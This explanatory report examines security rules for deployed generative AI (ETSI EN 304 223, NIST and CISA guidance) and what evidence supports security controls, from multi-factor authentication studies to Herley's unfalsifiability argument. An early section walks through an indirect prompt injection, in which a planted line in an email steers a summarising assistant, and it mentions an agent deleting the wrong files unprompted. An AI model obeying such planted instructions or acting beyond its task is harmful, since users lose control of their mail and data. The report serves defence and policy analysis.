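# Security rules for deployed generative AI systems: their evidence and their maturity

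## What the security rules for generative AI cover

Generative AI systems are software built around a model that produces text, code, images or actions. They include chatbots and writing assistants, as well as agents, which can send email, run code or take other actions through tools with limited human supervision. Since about 2023, governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published security rules for these systems. In this report, a security rule is any written statement of what someone should do to secure a system, from a statute to a ranked list on a website. The rules matter most for deployed systems, meaning those with real users or connections to real data.

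Conventional network security, which protects ordinary computers, software, accounts and networks, draws on decades of experience with break-ins, while the rules for generative AI are a few years old at most. An organisation can follow one of these newer rules fully and still not know whether doing so makes an attack less likely to succeed.

### The parts of a deployed system

The model is only one component of a deployed generative AI system. On its own, a large language model (LLM) can only take in text and produce more text. The application's builder adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that defines the assistant's role and limits. Other software fetches documents, web pages or emails and adds them to the model's input. Many systems also keep a memory of earlier sessions. Tools let the model's output trigger actions outside the conversation, such as a web search or a payment.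 They work through accounts, each with its own permissions.

Those permissions limit how much damage the system can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A better model would not fix either problem, because the fault is in the account settings.

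Responsibility usually falls on three parties. A model provider trains the model and sells access to it. An application builder writes the system prompt and connects the data and tools. A deploying organisation uses the product with its own staff, files and accounts. One company can be all three. The European standards body ETSI divides the roles a little differently in its standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its "Developers" include both model providers and application builders, and its "System Operators" are roughly the deploying organisations. It also adds "Data Custodians", who control permissions over the data. Under the standard, developers who find a threat they cannot resolve must tell the operators, who must tell the users.

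That allocation is less settled than it looks on paper. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a May 2026 meeting held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In its summary, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as something to clarify. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.)

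### Prompt injection and other attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the model will read, often a document or a web page, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, an assistant that summarises a person's email might follow an instruction planted in one of the messages. The name dates from 2022.

1. The user asks for a summary of today's unread messages.
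2. The application fetches the messages and joins everything into a single prompt: the builder's instructions, the user's request and the full text of the emails.
3. One email, from a stranger, is an ordinary notice about a bake sale, except that its last line tells any assistant summarising it to finish with the word "pineapple".
4. The model calculates from the whole prompt which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. Nothing in this process reliably marks the stranger's line as material to summarise and the builder's lines as orders to follow.
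5. The user receives a summary that ends in "pineapple".

The stranger never logged in to anything. Specialists call this version indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model through content that somebody else feeds it. The fifth step does not always happen. Builders make it less likely by training models to give priority to the real instructions and by labeling outside content as data.

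A stray fruit is harmless, but if the assistant can also forward mail, someone could use the last line of the notice to request that instead. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises builders to treat the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools as the possible impact.

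The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and a carelessly built site runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the typed text to the database in a form that it can never run as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix because they have no internal separation between commands and data and only predict the next token. Labels and training add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, and that builders should limit what a misled model is able to do. This is a hedged judgement about current models and falls well short of a proof, but the mechanism behind it is clear.

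The rules also cover several other attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker adds malicious material to a model's training data to make the model misbehave. ETSI expects developers to discover this after training, if at all. In data leakage, the system reveals information to someone who has no right to it. The information may come from documents the system can access or from its training data, which well-chosen questions can draw out. Model theft is copying a model, either by stealing its weights (the numbers that training produces) or by querying it often enough to build an imitation. A supply-chain compromise begins in a component from an outside supplier. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling add-on in a customer-support agent and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

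### Four ideas from network security

Much of the vocabulary in the rules comes from conventional network security, and four of its ideas turn up constantly.

A control is a specific safeguard, such as limiting who can open a file or logging who opened it. After the preamble, most rules consist of controls.

A catalogued vulnerability is a known flaw with a public number. The main catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), dates from 1999. For instance, CVE-2021-44228 identifies a flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used logging program. Suppliers, customers and investigators in different countries can use the number to be sure they mean the same flaw.

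A patch is the supplier's correction to the software. An incident report describes what went wrong. Depending on the rule, it goes to the people affected, a regulator or the public.

ETSI's standard applies all of this to AI. Developers and operators have to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports and test a plan for managing incidents, and developers have to supply patches "where possible". That qualifier matters because the weakness behind prompt injection lies in how current language models handle text. A supplier can close one route for prompt injection in one product, and that route can have a CVE number, but the patch doesn't remove the underlying weakness.

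The definition of an incident has to be broader too. A conventional security incident usually involves an attacker. The NIST workshop also counted harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so an agent that deletes the wrong files without outside prompting would qualify.

### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Readers of the American rules will encounter "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". President Trump directed federal agencies to make this change in an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers, and that it gives SI the existing legal definition of AI. The new term therefore covers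 the same systems, including simple prediction software. Technology companies, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond any human one.

| Earlier name | Name since the order |
|---|---|
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
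| Artificial Intelligence Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) |
| NIST AI 100-2, a classification of attacks on machine learning | NIST SP 2400-102, in draft |

The change in wording has been uneven. NIST (2026) issued the draft classification of attacks on 9 November in the new wording. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a retitled topic page, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence".

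### Which rules bind whom

Laws are the most binding of these rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide or use AI systems. An American executive order is narrower because it directs the government's own bodies. In June 2026, for example, the president ordered the Committee on National Security Systems to make cyber defence a priority within 30 days (Federal Register, 2026).

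A formal standard is a document that a recognised body adopts by a set procedure, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. According to ETSI's guide for standards writers, once the EU's Official Journal cites a "harmonised" standard under a particular law, a product that complies with the standard has a presumption of conformity with the matching parts of that law. A company can still prove compliance another way, but using the standard is easier. The foreword of EN 304 223 does not present it as a harmonised standard. EN 304 223 sets a baseline (a minimum for every system in scope), and companies choose whether to adopt it.

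Frameworks structure risk management but leave most of the choices to the organisation. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its AI Risk Management Framework are the best-known American examples. A profile applies a framework to one field, such as critical infrastructure.

A control catalogue is a list of safeguards to choose from. The standard American one, NIST's SP 800-53, is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for everyone else. An overlay adapts a catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

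Official guidance is advice from a government body. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners released guidance on agents on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them unrestricted access. There is no penalty for ignoring this advice. The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) are also voluntary, and mainly concern organisations that train or test very capable agents.

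Industry lists of security risks have no official standing, but developers read them. The best known is from OWASP, a software security non-profit, which ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models.

A document's label does not determine how much pressure it puts on organizations to comply. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) wrote a framework for judging how banks use AI, and it is meant for the examiners who inspect those banks, so a bank would be unwise to treat it as optional.

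### "Shall", "should" and "may"

In a standard, the verb in each provision shows how firm that provision is. ETSI's guide uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation that an organisation is expected to follow unless it has a strong reason not to, and "may" for a permission. ETSI forbids its drafters to use "must" in place of "shall". It also keeps requirements out of its technical reports and guides, so a reader can tell from the type of document whether it can contain them.

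In EN 304 223, "System Operators shall log system and user actions" is a requirement, while the neighbouring provision that "System Operators should analyse their logs" for signs of a breach or unexpected behaviour is only a recommendation. An operator that keeps complete logs but has a good reason for never analysing them could therefore still conform to the standard.

No provision in the standard uses "may". The closest wording is that developers "can" make the record of changes to system prompts available to operators and users. Under ETSI's guide, drafters should not write "can" when they mean "may", so this looks like a slip. It still clearly means that developers are free to choose whether to share the record.

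ETSI also tells its drafters that every requirement should be testable, at least in principle. The logging rule is easy to test, because an auditor can ask to see the logs. The provision that systems shall be designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is harder to test, because it specifies neither the attacks nor an acceptable rate of failure, although a companion ETSI document gives guidance on assessment. Such tests show only whether an operator did what the rule requires. Different evidence is needed to establish whether operators who keep logs have fewer or smaller incidents than those who don't.

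## What counts as evidence for a security rule, and what makes a rule mature

People who defend a security rule are usually defending several claims at once, and support for one claim easily passes for support for the others. Suppose a rule requires an email assistant to get a person's approval before it forwards a message outside the company. The case for the rule could rest on any of five claims:

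| Claim | For the approval rule | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat exists | Attackers can plant instructions that make assistants forward mail | A demonstration or a real incident |
| The mechanism is sound | A misled model cannot send mail alone if the mail software waits for a person's click | Reasoning about the design, or a proof |
| The control works in a test | Testers plant instructions, and fewer messages get out | A test with and without the approval step |
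| The control reduces harm in use | Companies with the approval step lose less mail to attackers | A comparison of outcomes between similar companies |
| Organisations can carry it out | Staff read the requests and don't switch the feature off within a week | Observation of staff at work |

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. CompCert, for example, is a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run) with a mathematical proof of correctness. In 2011 John Regehr, who stress-tests compilers with randomly generated programs, reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert. According to *The HACMS program*, an account of research on proving software correct, CompCert's bugs were in a part the proof didn't cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. Six CPU-years of testing found no faults in CompCert's middle stages, where Regehr had found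 faults in every other compiler he tested. A sound mechanism is therefore very useful, but only as far as its assumptions hold, and the approval step assumes that the person who clicks has read the message.

A security measure that works in a test may not work in use. *Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) describes a password-strength meter that led people to choose better passwords in a laboratory experiment. The meter had no discernible effect in a longer field study, on accounts that people cared less about.

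### Ranking the evidence that a control reduces harm

Legislators and customers want a rule to reduce harm, and that is the hardest of these claims to support. Medicine has formal rankings of evidence for this sort of problem. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* sets out one from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, with five levels for evidence that a treatment does harm. A comparable ranking for security controls would run from expert judgement up to randomised trials.

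Expert judgement is available before anything has gone wrong, when someone has to write the first version of a rule. Experts can reject controls that make no technical sense, but their judgement alone cannot establish how large an effect is or settle disagreements between them.

Analogy is slightly better evidence, because it draws on a control's record in another setting. A control that has protected ordinary accounts for years may also protect an agent's account, but this depends on whether the two cases share a mechanism. The standard fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompt injection, as David C argued, even though the two attacks resemble each other.

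Laboratory evidence comes from tests under conditions that the testers choose. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers can repeat an attack and change one thing at a time, so a good test shows cause and effect within the test, but it can't show which attacks real criminals will choose. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of field studies, describes a test of the British Cyber Essentials scheme, a short list of basic controls. Researchers drew 200 known vulnerabilities at random and checked them against four imaginary firms. The controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the vulnerabilities that affected those firms. But the exercise assumed that the firms installed patches promptly, and real attackers exploit only about 5% of vulnerabilities, which they don't pick at random. A more demanding test uses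 an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Even then, a failure of the defence is more informative than a pass, because if the testers got through, somebody else could too.

Field evidence comes from systems in real use, and its simplest form is the incident report. Incident reports can show that a threat is real and how an attacker got in, sometimes past a control that should have stopped the attack. Ten reports of break-ins at companies with an approval step don't give a break-in rate for such companies, because nobody has counted the ones that had the step and no break-in. Reports also cover only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

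An observational comparison sets incident counts at organisations that use a control against counts at organisations that don't, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, analysed a government survey of Israeli firms and found that firms with more precautions reported more incidents. The precautions are unlikely to have caused the incidents, because firms often buy precautions after an attack and attractive targets buy more of them.

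To get around this, Gandal and colleagues looked at whether each of 993 firms said it had fully implemented a government security directive from 2017, well before the period in which the survey counted incidents. Firms that had done so used slightly more of the 20 listed precautions on average (15.8, against 14.7), and fewer of them reported an incident (42%, against 49%). When the estimate used only the differences in precautions associated with the directive, the sign reversed, and more precautions meant fewer incidents. This method works only if the directive affected incidents solely through the listed precautions. Firms that follow directives may also be more watchful in ways the survey didn't measure, and the estimate would then wrongly attribute the effect of that watchfulness to the precautions. The data were also self-reported, and an "incident" could be a failed attempt.

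A randomised trial assigns a security control by chance, so the groups with and without it contain similar numbers of watchful firms and attractive targets. None of the 18 field studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* was a randomised trial. Few companies would agree to go without a safeguard for the sake of research, although a supplier that can't switch on a new control for all its customers at once could choose the order by lottery. Even a randomised trial measures only the effect on the attackers who were active at the time, over months rather than years.

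Spring and colleagues object to putting trials alone at the top of any ranking of evidence. They argue that researchers need to understand a mechanism before they can decide which trial to run, and that meteorologists do respectable science without creating hurricanes to study. That seems right, so the ranking works best as a guide to what each kind of evidence can add. An observational comparison that agrees with a well-understood mechanism may deserve more trust than a small trial of something nobody can explain.

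### The argument that rules can only accumulate

A shortage of data is not the whole problem. Many security measures rest on a justification that no data could contradict, according to Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues roughly as follows:

1. People want a security measure to prevent bad outcomes in the future, with no end date.
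2. A break-in shows that a system was insecure. No observation shows that a system is secure, because a quiet past is compatible with a break-in tomorrow.
3. To call a measure necessary is to say that every system without it is insecure.
4. Refuting this would take one secure system that lacks the measure.
5. By step 2, nobody can identify such a system, so no observation can refute the claim.

The same argument can be stated in terms of sets. Let Y be the systems that will avoid bad outcomes and X the systems that have the measure. "X is necessary" means that every system in Y is also in X. A counterexample would be a system in Y but outside X, and nobody can observe that a system is in Y. Herley had used a six-letter, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't establish what will happen in year sixteen.

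To claim that a measure is enough is to say that every system with the measure is secure, so a single break-in at such a system refutes the claim. A new attack can always justify adding a measure to the list, but no observation can justify removing one. People still drop measures when they run short of money or patience, but not necessarily the useless ones.

Lists that grow this way can become impossible to follow. Using a unique password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to the next. Herley notes that a person with 100 accounts who treats this measure as necessary, and whose passwords each have 40 random bits, must memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 places of pi. There is also no principled way to choose which measures to skip. In a survey that Herley cites, 231 security experts disagreed widely about how important different pieces of advice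 were for ordinary users.

A defender of a measure can retreat to the milder claim that it *improves* security. Herley lists three ways to explain away a study that finds no difference between organisations with and without the measure. The measure may be a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until the ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. Or the attack may be so rare that the study was too small to detect a difference. Each explanation is sometimes correct, but if one is always available, evidence can't refute the milder claim either. Calling the measure a "best practice" avoids making a claim.

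Herley's remedy is to state beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For the approval rule, the prediction might be that among companies whose assistants receive planted instructions every month, those with the approval step will lose less mail, and the rule has failed if they don't.

Herley and van Oorschot give an example of what happens without such a commitment in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017). In the late 1970s Morris and Thompson recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and special characters, reasonably assuming this would push users towards random-looking strings. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to check what users were choosing. For three decades few people checked, while organisations put great effort into making users comply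 with the character requirement. Recent measurements show that the requirement does not have the predicted effect.

### Replies to Herley

Herley himself gives the most useful reply to the unfalsifiability argument when he grants that claims about observed outcomes are testable. For example, the claim that organisations with a control will have fewer break-ins than similar organisations without it can turn out to be false. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* relies on this kind of claim when it ranks controls by the outcomes in its 18 studies. The unfalsifiability argument therefore defeats claims that a control is necessary, but not estimates of how much it helps.

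An organisation can also justify dropping a measure without proving that its benefit is zero. A large enough comparison sets an upper limit on the benefit, and if even that much benefit isn't worth the money and effort the measure takes, the organisation has good reason to stop. Herley's logic still holds, but much of the practical difficulty disappears where someone has collected the data.

Another way to challenge a security rule is to show that it doesn't work the way it is supposed to. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords regularly, on the assumption that a new password would lock out anyone who knew the old one. Herley and van Oorschot describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. The experiment undermined the reason for requiring password changes, which for practical purposes is nearly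 as good as finding a secure system that doesn't require them.

Spring and colleagues reject the demand for falsifiable claims, which in their view comes from a philosophy of science that philosophers have largely abandoned. Biologists build explanations of how something works from several kinds of structured observation, including case studies, and rarely wait for one decisive counterexample. Security researchers can work the same way. Spring and colleagues accept many of the practical recommendations in Herley and van Oorschot's paper, so the dispute is partly about how to describe good practice. It matters when deciding how much weight to give a plausible mechanism before anyone has measured results. The old password rules had a plausible mechanism, which kept people from checking whether the rules worked.

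### A firm that follows every rule and is never attacked

Suppose a firm follows every published rule for its AI assistant and detects no attacks for a year. This doesn't show that the controls work, because the year might have looked the same without them. The controls may have deterred attackers, but it's also possible that no attacker had heard of the firm, or that someone got in and the firm, which keeps complete logs but never analyses them, didn't notice.

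Suppose instead that attackers tried fifty times and failed every time. This is some evidence that the controls together stop attacks of that sort, but it doesn't show which of the controls stopped them.

Data from more firms would help. Suppose 300 comparable deployments run for a year without an incident. If each has a probability *p* of an incident in the year, the chance that none of the 300 has one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. A true rate above 1% would therefore produce this record less than 5% of the time, so by the usual convention 1% is the highest rate still compatible with the data. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as about 3/*n* after *n* cases with no event. For a supplier with 50,000 customers, a rate of 1% would mean 500 incidents a year.

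Even that limit is too low unless several conditions hold. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any "zero events" result how thoroughly the researchers looked for events, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the 300 firms notice only half of their incidents, the limit doubles to 2%. If they ran their assistants for only a month, the limit is 1% a month, or about 11% a year. The calculation also assumes that the deployments are independent. If all 300 use the same model, one new attack could work on all of them in the same week, so they may amount to far fewer than 300 separate trials.

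A clean record without a comparison group also can't show that a control made any difference. For that, a study needs two groups, and they have to be large. A standard formula, which *Statistical primer* gives for comparing two proportions, puts the number needed in each group at

n = [ 1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two incident rates and *p̄* is their average. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a control that cuts yearly incidents from 2% to 1%, the result is about 2,300 organisations in each group. Other cases differ a good deal:

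| Yearly rate without the control | Yearly rate with it | Organisations per group | Expected incidents, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | 40 and 20 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 10,800 | 216 and 162 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 | 47 and 24 |

A study needs roughly 60 to 70 incidents in total to detect a halving of the incident rate, whatever the starting rate. When incidents are rare, that takes a great many organisations. This also limits Herley's third excuse. With a starting rate of 2% and 200 organisations per group, a halving would produce about four incidents in one group and two in the other, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence against an effect. The same finding would be useful evidence with 2,300 organisations per group. These figures assume random assignment, and a larger sample won't correct for firms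 that bought their controls after a break-in.

### Why old samples lose value

Evidence that a security control works can become outdated because attackers adapt. While only a few firms use a control, attackers can choose easier targets, so a comparison of firms with and without it will show a large effect. Once every firm has it, attackers lose those easier targets and have a strong reason to find a way around it. A drug trial from 2010, by contrast, is still informative about the drug, because the molecule is the same and most illnesses don't change in response to a published trial.

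The systems also change. When a provider replaces the model, a builder rewrites the system prompt, or a customer connects a payment tool, last year's 300 deployments become a little less like this year's. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* excluded studies from before 2017 because the threat had changed, for example through the spread of ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays).

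Spring and colleagues argue that research can be useful even when its subject changes rapidly. Some experiments are fast enough to keep up. An automated analysis of a malicious program can produce a list of addresses to block within about 15 minutes, and the list doesn't have to stay useful for long. Other findings last because they concern something more stable. By the same reasoning, evidence for a filter for suspicious wording will probably go out of date quickly, but evidence that an assistant can't make payments without access to a payment account should still hold if the model changes.

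### Four tests of a rule's maturity

A rule is mature to the extent that people have tried it in practice, measured its effect and corrected it. Judging this takes four separate tests, and a rule can pass one and fail another.

A rule's maturity depends first on how long it has been used and in how many different settings, since a rule used in banks for ten years may never have been tested in a school or a small clinic. A major change in the technology also makes a rule at least somewhat less mature.

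Another test is whether people have agreed on names for the types of failure. If two companies describe the same failure differently, nobody can combine their reports. CVE numbers solved this problem for software flaws, and CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue also identifies the flaws that attackers actually use. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* suggests that such public record-keeping may partly explain why patching promptly works as well as it does.

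The rule also needs a measured effect. A published study must have compared outcomes in real use with and without the rule, and reported the size of the difference. The study must be large enough that finding no difference would be meaningful evidence. A good laboratory result is a reason to run such a study, but it doesn't meet this requirement.

Finally, a mature rule needs a working process for correction: a body responsible for the text, a way for users to report that a provision failed, and some history of acting on the reports. Deletions are stronger evidence of such a process than additions because, if Herley is right, any list of rules will grow. A rule-making body that has withdrawn a requirement because of evidence has shown that it can correct its rules, which most have not shown.

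Age alone does not show that a rule is well supported or mature. Password composition rules were about thirty years old before anyone seriously checked them. Popularity is no better a guide, because organisations copy each other, and a thousand firms that adopt a rule because others did provide little more evidence than one. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Finnish security managers that found evidence of herding, a "let's follow others" approach to choosing controls.

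Maturity models grade organisations rather than rules, typically on a scale from improvised to well-managed practice, so a company can earn the top grade by following an untested rule flawlessly. An organisation's maturity can also distort the evidence about a rule. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reviews a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step does not obviously help a company restore its files. More likely, well-run organisations tend to use multi-factor authentication and also recover better from attacks.

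## How good the evidence is for conventional network security

The rules for conventional networks are the obvious standard of comparison for the newer AI rules, but it is easy to overestimate the evidence behind them. Over almost forty years, people have developed good ways to count security failures. They have used those counts to test only a small part of what the rules require, and some of the oldest rules did badly.

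### How security failures became countable

In November 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. The administrators trying to stop it had no agreed place to share what they knew. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where specialists collect reports of flaws and help suppliers fix them. Many large technology companies later set up similar teams of their own. Other institutions followed, and each made something new countable:

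| Institution | Since | What people can count with it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT teams | 1988 | Flaws and attacks reported to one place |
| CVE numbers | 1999 | Distinct flaws, without counting any twice |
| CVSS severity scores | 2005 | How serious a flaw could be, from 0 to 10 |
| Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report | 2008 | How attackers got in, year by year |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | 2021 | Flaws that attackers have used |
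| Studies of insurance claims | about 2022 | Insured firms that lost money |

Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. They describe how much damage a flaw could do, but attackers ignore most flaws. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* points out that a rule to patch every severe flaw within a week therefore wastes a good deal of work. A small IT team can use the catalogue of exploited flaws to start with the ones that criminals are using.

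Verizon's yearly report covers how breaches begin, using records from its own investigators, law enforcement and industry (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). The 2026 edition covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). In that period, 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition. Exploited flaws had overtaken stolen login details for the first time in 19 years (Verizon, 2026).

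These figures are shares of a total, so one can rise simply because another fell. If better login security stopped half of the break-ins that use stolen passwords, the share that began with a software flaw would rise even if attackers exploited no more flaws than before. Data on breaches also leave out the organisations that avoided one. Insurers can fill part of that gap, because they know which customers made a claim and which did not.

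### What the outcome studies found

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, by Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour, combines 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. The studies measured very different things: some counted insurance claims, and others counted infected computers. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 measured links between a security practice and an outcome, then looked for practices that repeatedly ranked near the top.

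Two measures were associated with fewer incidents. The first was reducing the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach, by closing unused connections and switching off unneeded services. The second was installing patches quickly. Among customers of the insurer Coalition, firms with even one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Running software that its maker no longer supported had the strongest association with claims in Coalition's data, with an odds ratio of 3.69.

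A web-hosting company's size, measured by the number of internet addresses and domains it managed, explained 71% of the variation in criminal abuse of its services. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

The ranking is also biased towards controls that are easy to measure. Anyone can scan a company from outside for open connections and missing patches, but studying its internal controls requires the company's cooperation. Woods and Seymour therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from a lack of findings about a control.

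Commercial interests are harder to allow for. A supplier is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product fails, and industry reports often leave out details of their methods. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* has two authors, who both list an affiliation with the insurer Coalition, whose claims report is one of the 18 studies. They offer the reasonable defence that the best-performing practices are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell. An insurer also loses money if it misjudges which customers will claim, so it has more reason than a software supplier to get the answer right.

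*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares individual controls in unusual detail. It matches organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Each control's "signal strength" is the incident rate among organisations without the control divided by the rate among those with it. A signal strength of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

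| Control | Signal strength | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on each computer | 2.23 | 82% |
| High-severity flaws patched within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Critical flaws patched within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

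The top result is uncertain because so few firms lacked the control. In a sample of 1,000, only 40 would lack it, and a handful of incidents among those 40 could change the ratio considerably. Firms without such a common control probably lacked others too, and the analysts examined each control separately, so the result may partly reflect those other gaps.

The patching results are also odd. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet patching them quickly was less strongly associated with having fewer incidents. A likely explanation is that only very well-run firms patched high-severity flaws within a week, and that those firms had fewer incidents for many reasons.

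Marsh has since repeated the exercise with answers from thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. This is surprising, since a rehearsal prepares staff for what happens after a break-in. Marsh suggests that planning also prompts firms to improve their other defences. But rehearsals could equally be a sign of a careful firm, in which case carefulness may also explain part of every other result.

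The evidence is more persuasive for software that detects attacks on individual computers. Each additional 25% of a firm's computers with this software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. Careful firms may install it more widely and have fewer breaches for other reasons, but breaches should become less likely as coverage rises if the software works.

### Multi-factor authentication for accounts and for companies

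Two findings about multi-factor authentication seem to conflict, but both may be right. Microsoft's researchers found that it prevents almost every account takeover, while Marsh McLennan found it to be among the weakest of the controls it tested.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity and found 1,525 compromised accounts with multi-factor authentication and 15,195 without it. The specialists could not review everything, so to estimate the totals, the researchers divided each count by the estimated share of compromises that the specialists had seen. That share was 2.2% to 3.0% for accounts with multi-factor authentication and 0.18% to 0.26% for those without it.

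The division gives about 59,000 compromised accounts with multi-factor authentication (0.0079% of that group) and 7.1 million without it (1.0071%). The reduction in risk is therefore 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2%.

This result depends heavily on the estimated shares. The two groups' raw counts differ by a factor of 10, but their final estimates differ by a factor of about 120. The published rates imply that the groups were similar in size, so the reduction would have been about 90% if the specialists had seen the same share of compromises in both. Organisations also chose whether to require the second step, and more careful organisations were probably more likely to require it.

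Another test in the same study avoids most of these problems. Among accounts with leaked passwords, the researchers found 7,861 that had multi-factor authentication and that attackers had tried to enter with the stolen password. Multi-factor authentication stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Because the attackers already had the right password, it's hard to attribute their failure to anything else.

Codes sent by text message failed to stop 1.66% of attacks, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's own app. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective, but that figure compares failure rates. It makes the difference between stopping 98.3% and 99.0% of attacks sound much larger than it is. All the authors work for Microsoft, which makes the app and sells the login service.

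In Marsh McLennan's data, firms that required multi-factor authentication for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive systems had about 30% fewer incidents, a signal strength of only 1.44. For administrator accounts alone, the signal strength was 0.85, so firms with the requirement had slightly more incidents than firms without it.

This is partly because a company has many accounts, and an attacker may need only one unprotected account. Attackers can also bypass the login page by exploiting a software flaw, and large firms attract more capable attackers. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack but only 76% of targeted ones. There is therefore excellent evidence that multi-factor authentication protects accounts, but much weaker evidence that it protects whole companies.

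### The evaluation of Cyber Essentials

Britain has tried to evaluate a whole package of controls, the Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection from malicious software, and security updates. The earlier exercise with four imaginary firms did not establish whether certified organisations suffer fewer attacks. In 2023 the government commissioned an evaluation of the scheme.

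Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) compares survey responses from 606 current and former certificate holders with those from 516 organisations that had never held one. The evaluators chose not to measure the effect on successful attacks, because attacks may be rare and victims may not disclose them. They relied mainly on what organisations reported about themselves.

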